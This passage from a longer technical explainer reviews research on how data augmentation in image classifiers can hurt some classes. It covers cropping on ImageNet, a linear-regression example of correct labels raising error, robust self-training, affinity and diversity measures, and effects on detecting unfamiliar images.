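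Such large losses were rare. In a statistical test at the 95% level, cropping failed to improve accuracy on 4.5% of the classes for a ResNet-50, 1.0% for a small vision transformer and 0.1% for a small ConvNeXt.

The losses can carry over to new tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze the pretrained networks and trained only a new last layer to recognise the species in iNaturalist. For one species, accuracy was 70% without random crops in pretraining and 30% with them. This is an extreme case among 10,000 classes, but someone who needed to recognise that species and chose a network by its average ImageNet accuracy would have chosen the wrong one.

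Mislabelled crops can't be the only cause of uneven effects across classes. Weight decay, which penalises large weights and doesn't alter the images, also helped some classes and hurt others.

Balestriero and colleagues tried to prevent cropping from harming some classes by applying it only to the classes that benefit. The other classes still lost accuracy at about the same rate as before, even though the network never trained on crops of them. The researchers suggest that cropping most of the training set biases the network as a whole.

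### Ambiguous labels and overlapping classes

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, argue more specifically that cropping can make a network confuse related classes. For example, a small crop from a picture of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". The network then learns to call wheels cars, and accuracy on the separate "wheel" class falls. Leaving the wheel pictures uncropped doesn't help, because the misleading crops come from the car pictures.

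They also found that many of the reported accuracy losses did not reflect real mistakes. ImageNet gives each picture one label, although several may be correct, so they scored the networks again with ReaL, a set of labels that lists every plausible answer for each picture. For the 50 classes that had lost most under the original labels, the average loss shrank from 5% to 1%. The number of classes that lost more than four points fell from 83 to 37.

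Barn spiders were the most striking example in the earlier work. In Kirichenko and colleagues' networks, strong cropping lowered accuracy on them from 63% to 47% with the original labels, but it gave the best accuracy of any setting with the ReaL labels.

To explain the remaining losses, they examined which classes the networks confused. The table covers the most affected classes other than animals, whose labels are less reliable.

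| Confused classes | Share of confusions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Practically identical classes | 16% | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

Confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" does no harm, but calling a bath towel a pillow is an error that ambiguous labels don't explain. Random colour changes caused similar confusions, often between classes that differ in colour or texture.

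To fix this, Kirichenko and colleagues cropped the "car" class less, rather than the "wheel" class. They identified the classes that networks wrongly predicted more often as cropping became stronger. For each of these classes, they chose the crop strength that minimised the sum of two errors, pictures of the class that the network misclassified and other pictures that it assigned to the class. All other classes kept the strongest cropping. The table gives accuracy in percent under the original labels.

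| Cropping | All classes | 50 most affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for all classes (at least 8% kept) | 76.8 | 53.9 |
| Mild for all classes (at least 60% kept) | 74.7 | 59.1 |
| None for the classes that lose accuracy | 76.1 | 43.0 |
| Milder for 50 classes predicted too often | 76.7 | 56.3 |

The remedy recovered nearly half of the accuracy difference between strong and mild cropping on the affected classes, and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. It also worked for a small vision transformer, where adjusting the cropping for just ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the classes and crop strengths from errors on the validation images, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new images.

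Leaving the affected classes uncropped lowered their accuracy by 11 points. A likely reason is that close-ups in the training set then came almost entirely from other classes, so the network learned that a close-up of a wheel was nearly always a car.

Like cropping, mixing images affects some classes differently from others, according to *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023). *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that reduces the differences in accuracy between classes on five datasets.

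### When correct labels still raise the error

Augmentation can increase the error on ordinary data even when every altered example is correctly labelled and there is no noise. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this for linear regression. The result doesn't assume that the altered data have the same distribution as the original data, a condition under which augmentation reduces variance.

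Raghunathan and colleagues give an example with three inputs and one training point, (0, 0, 1). Suppose the true rule is *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₃, so *y* = 1 for this point. Many sets of weights fit the point exactly. They assume training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, which here is (0, 0, 1).

The true rule also gives *y* = 1 for the altered copy (1, 1, 0), so its label is correct. To fit both points, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest weights that fit are (½, ½, 1). The true weights are (1, 0, 1), so adding the copy moves the first weight closer to its true value but also raises the weight on *x*₂ from 0, which was correct, to ½.

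Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies in ordinary data. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the average squares of *x*₁ and *x*₂, and suppose the inputs are uncorrelated. The mean squared errors are

$$L_{\text{original}}=\lambda_1,\qquad L_{\text{augmented}}=\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{4}$$

Augmentation therefore increases the error if λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. For true weights θ₁ and θ₂ with a positive sum, Raghunathan and colleagues give the general condition for harm as

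$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

The error rises because the altered copy fixes only the sum of two weights, and the preference for small weights splits that sum in a way that has nothing to do with the data. The copy (1, 0, 0), which also has *y* = 1, would have given exactly the right weights. In this setting, augmentation can't increase the error if the original and altered examples together determine every weight, or if the inputs are uncorrelated and all vary equally.

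### Self-training with unlabelled data

Raghunathan and colleagues show that unlabelled data can prevent this harm. The method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new model on both sets, including altered versions of the examples.

In the linear version, the new model must fit the labelled examples exactly and give the same output for an example and its altered copies. Among the models that do this, the method chooses the one whose predictions on unlabelled data are closest to those of the ordinary model.

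In the example above, the first two weights must still add to 1. If *x*₂ varies much more than *x*₁, a large weight on *x*₂ would change many predictions, so the method puts most of the weight on *x*₁. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1).

| Training | Error if λ₂ = 1 | Error if λ₂ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original point only | 1 | 1 |
| With altered copy | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | 0.5 | 0.09 |

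Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression, robust self-training never has a larger error on ordinary data than the ordinary model. They then tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. The last column of the table gives accuracy under the worst perturbation they found for each image.

| Perturbation and training | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
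| Small pixel changes: standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Small pixel changes: adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Small pixel changes: adversarial with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Rotations and shifts: standard | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Rotations and shifts: random augmentation | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Rotations and shifts: random with self-training | 95.8% | 70.9% |

The guarantee for linear models didn't carry over fully to these networks. With small pixel changes, self-training recovered a little over half of the lost clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network was still nearly five points less accurate than one that used the same unlabelled images without adversarial training, which reached 96.4%.

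Random rotations and shifts didn't reduce clean accuracy here, although they lowered it by 2.6 points in Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. The limited-data explanation also has some support, because adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the labelled training set grew.

### Affinity and diversity

A developer would like to know whether an augmentation will help before relying on it. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, propose two measures for this. Affinity measures how far an augmentation moves the data from what a model has learned. Let *m* be a model trained on clean images and *A*(*m*, *D*) its accuracy on a dataset *D*. Then

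$$\text{affinity}=A(m,D'_{\text{val}})-A(m,D_{\text{val}})$$

where *D*ᵥₐₗ is a set of clean validation images and *D*′ᵥₐₗ contains altered versions of them. If the model is right on 90% of the clean images and 70% of the altered ones, the affinity is −20 points.

Diversity measures how hard the augmented data are to fit. It is the average loss on the augmented training images at the end of training:

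$$\text{diversity}=E_{D'_{\text{train}}}[L_{\text{train}}]$$

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured affinity and diversity for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Neither measure predicted clean accuracy well by itself. For example, rotating half of the CIFAR-10 images by 45 degrees had an affinity below −15 points but raised clean accuracy by more than two points. Augmentations with higher affinity did better than others with similar diversity, and higher diversity usually helped when affinity was similar.

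High diversity alone does not show that an augmentation is useful, because wrong labels also make data hard to fit. An augmentation designed only to maximise the training loss would erase the whole image. *DivAug* (2021) finds that diversity and closeness to the original images conflict to some extent, since more varied alterations tend to change images more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) cites later studies in which augmentation worked best when diversity and closeness were both high.

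Augmentation can make a model worse when it replaces the training images instead of adding to them. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues altered each training image only once, before training, almost every augmentation gave lower accuracy than clean images did. The altered images were less like the test images, and the network had no more distinct images to learn from.

An augmentation that harms a model when used for all of training can help if it stops early enough. Turning every training image upside down reduced accuracy by almost 50%, because the network never trained on upright pictures. Turning them upside down only for the first third of training, then switching to clean images, made the network slightly better than one trained on clean images throughout.

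These results concern clean accuracy. Affinity and diversity should not be expected to predict robustness, because each augmentation has a single value of each for a given model and dataset, while its effect depends on the test. Noise training, for example, can help on noisy images and hurt on foggy ones. A useful predictor would have to compare the augmentation with the particular shift, as Mintun and colleagues' minimal sample distance does. Measuring diversity also requires training the network to the end, and by then the developer could test the network directly.

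### Recognising that an image is unfamiliar

A classifier in use may encounter objects from classes it has never learned. It can't label them correctly, but a detector can try to flag them. Such detectors usually calculate a score from a trained network's outputs or internal features, and treat the image as unfamiliar if the score is below a threshold.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tests how training affects this ability by combining 21 detectors with 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different augmentations and other training methods. The eight test sets range from classes similar to those in ImageNet to handwritten digits and artificial images. The score is the AUROC, the area under the curve used in the stain-colour experiments, which here measures how well a detector ranks familiar images above unfamiliar ones.

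Detection improved with clean accuracy up to the level of the ordinary network, 76.2%, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38 for models below that level and −0.08 for models above it. The decline is too weak to show that higher accuracy generally harms detection, but some augmentations did much worse at detection than others. AugMix had 77.6% clean accuracy and an average AUROC of 89.7%. Mixup had the same clean accuracy but an AUROC of 84.1%, and CutMix had a higher clean accuracy, 78.6%, but an AUROC of 79.7%.

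Mixup and CutMix blend labels as well as images, so they go beyond augmentation in the strict sense. Krumpl and colleagues found that these methods compress a network's features and narrow the range of its highest output scores. Familiar and unfamiliar images then overlap more and are harder to tell apart.

The damage depends on the detector. The particular combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Some of the best detectors for an ordinary network, such as ReAct and SCALE, rely on patterns in its activations that other training methods change. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, scored only 1.7 points lower on average than on the ordinary network. For heavily augmented networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on such statistics or on distances between features. A developer who adds CutMix to improve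 accuracy should therefore test the detector again.

Mixing images doesn't always harm detection of unfamiliar images. *Informed Mixing* (2025) introduces GradMix, which mixes images using information about which parts matter to the network. Networks trained with it on CIFAR-10 detected images from CIFAR-100 and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as well as or better than earlier methods did.
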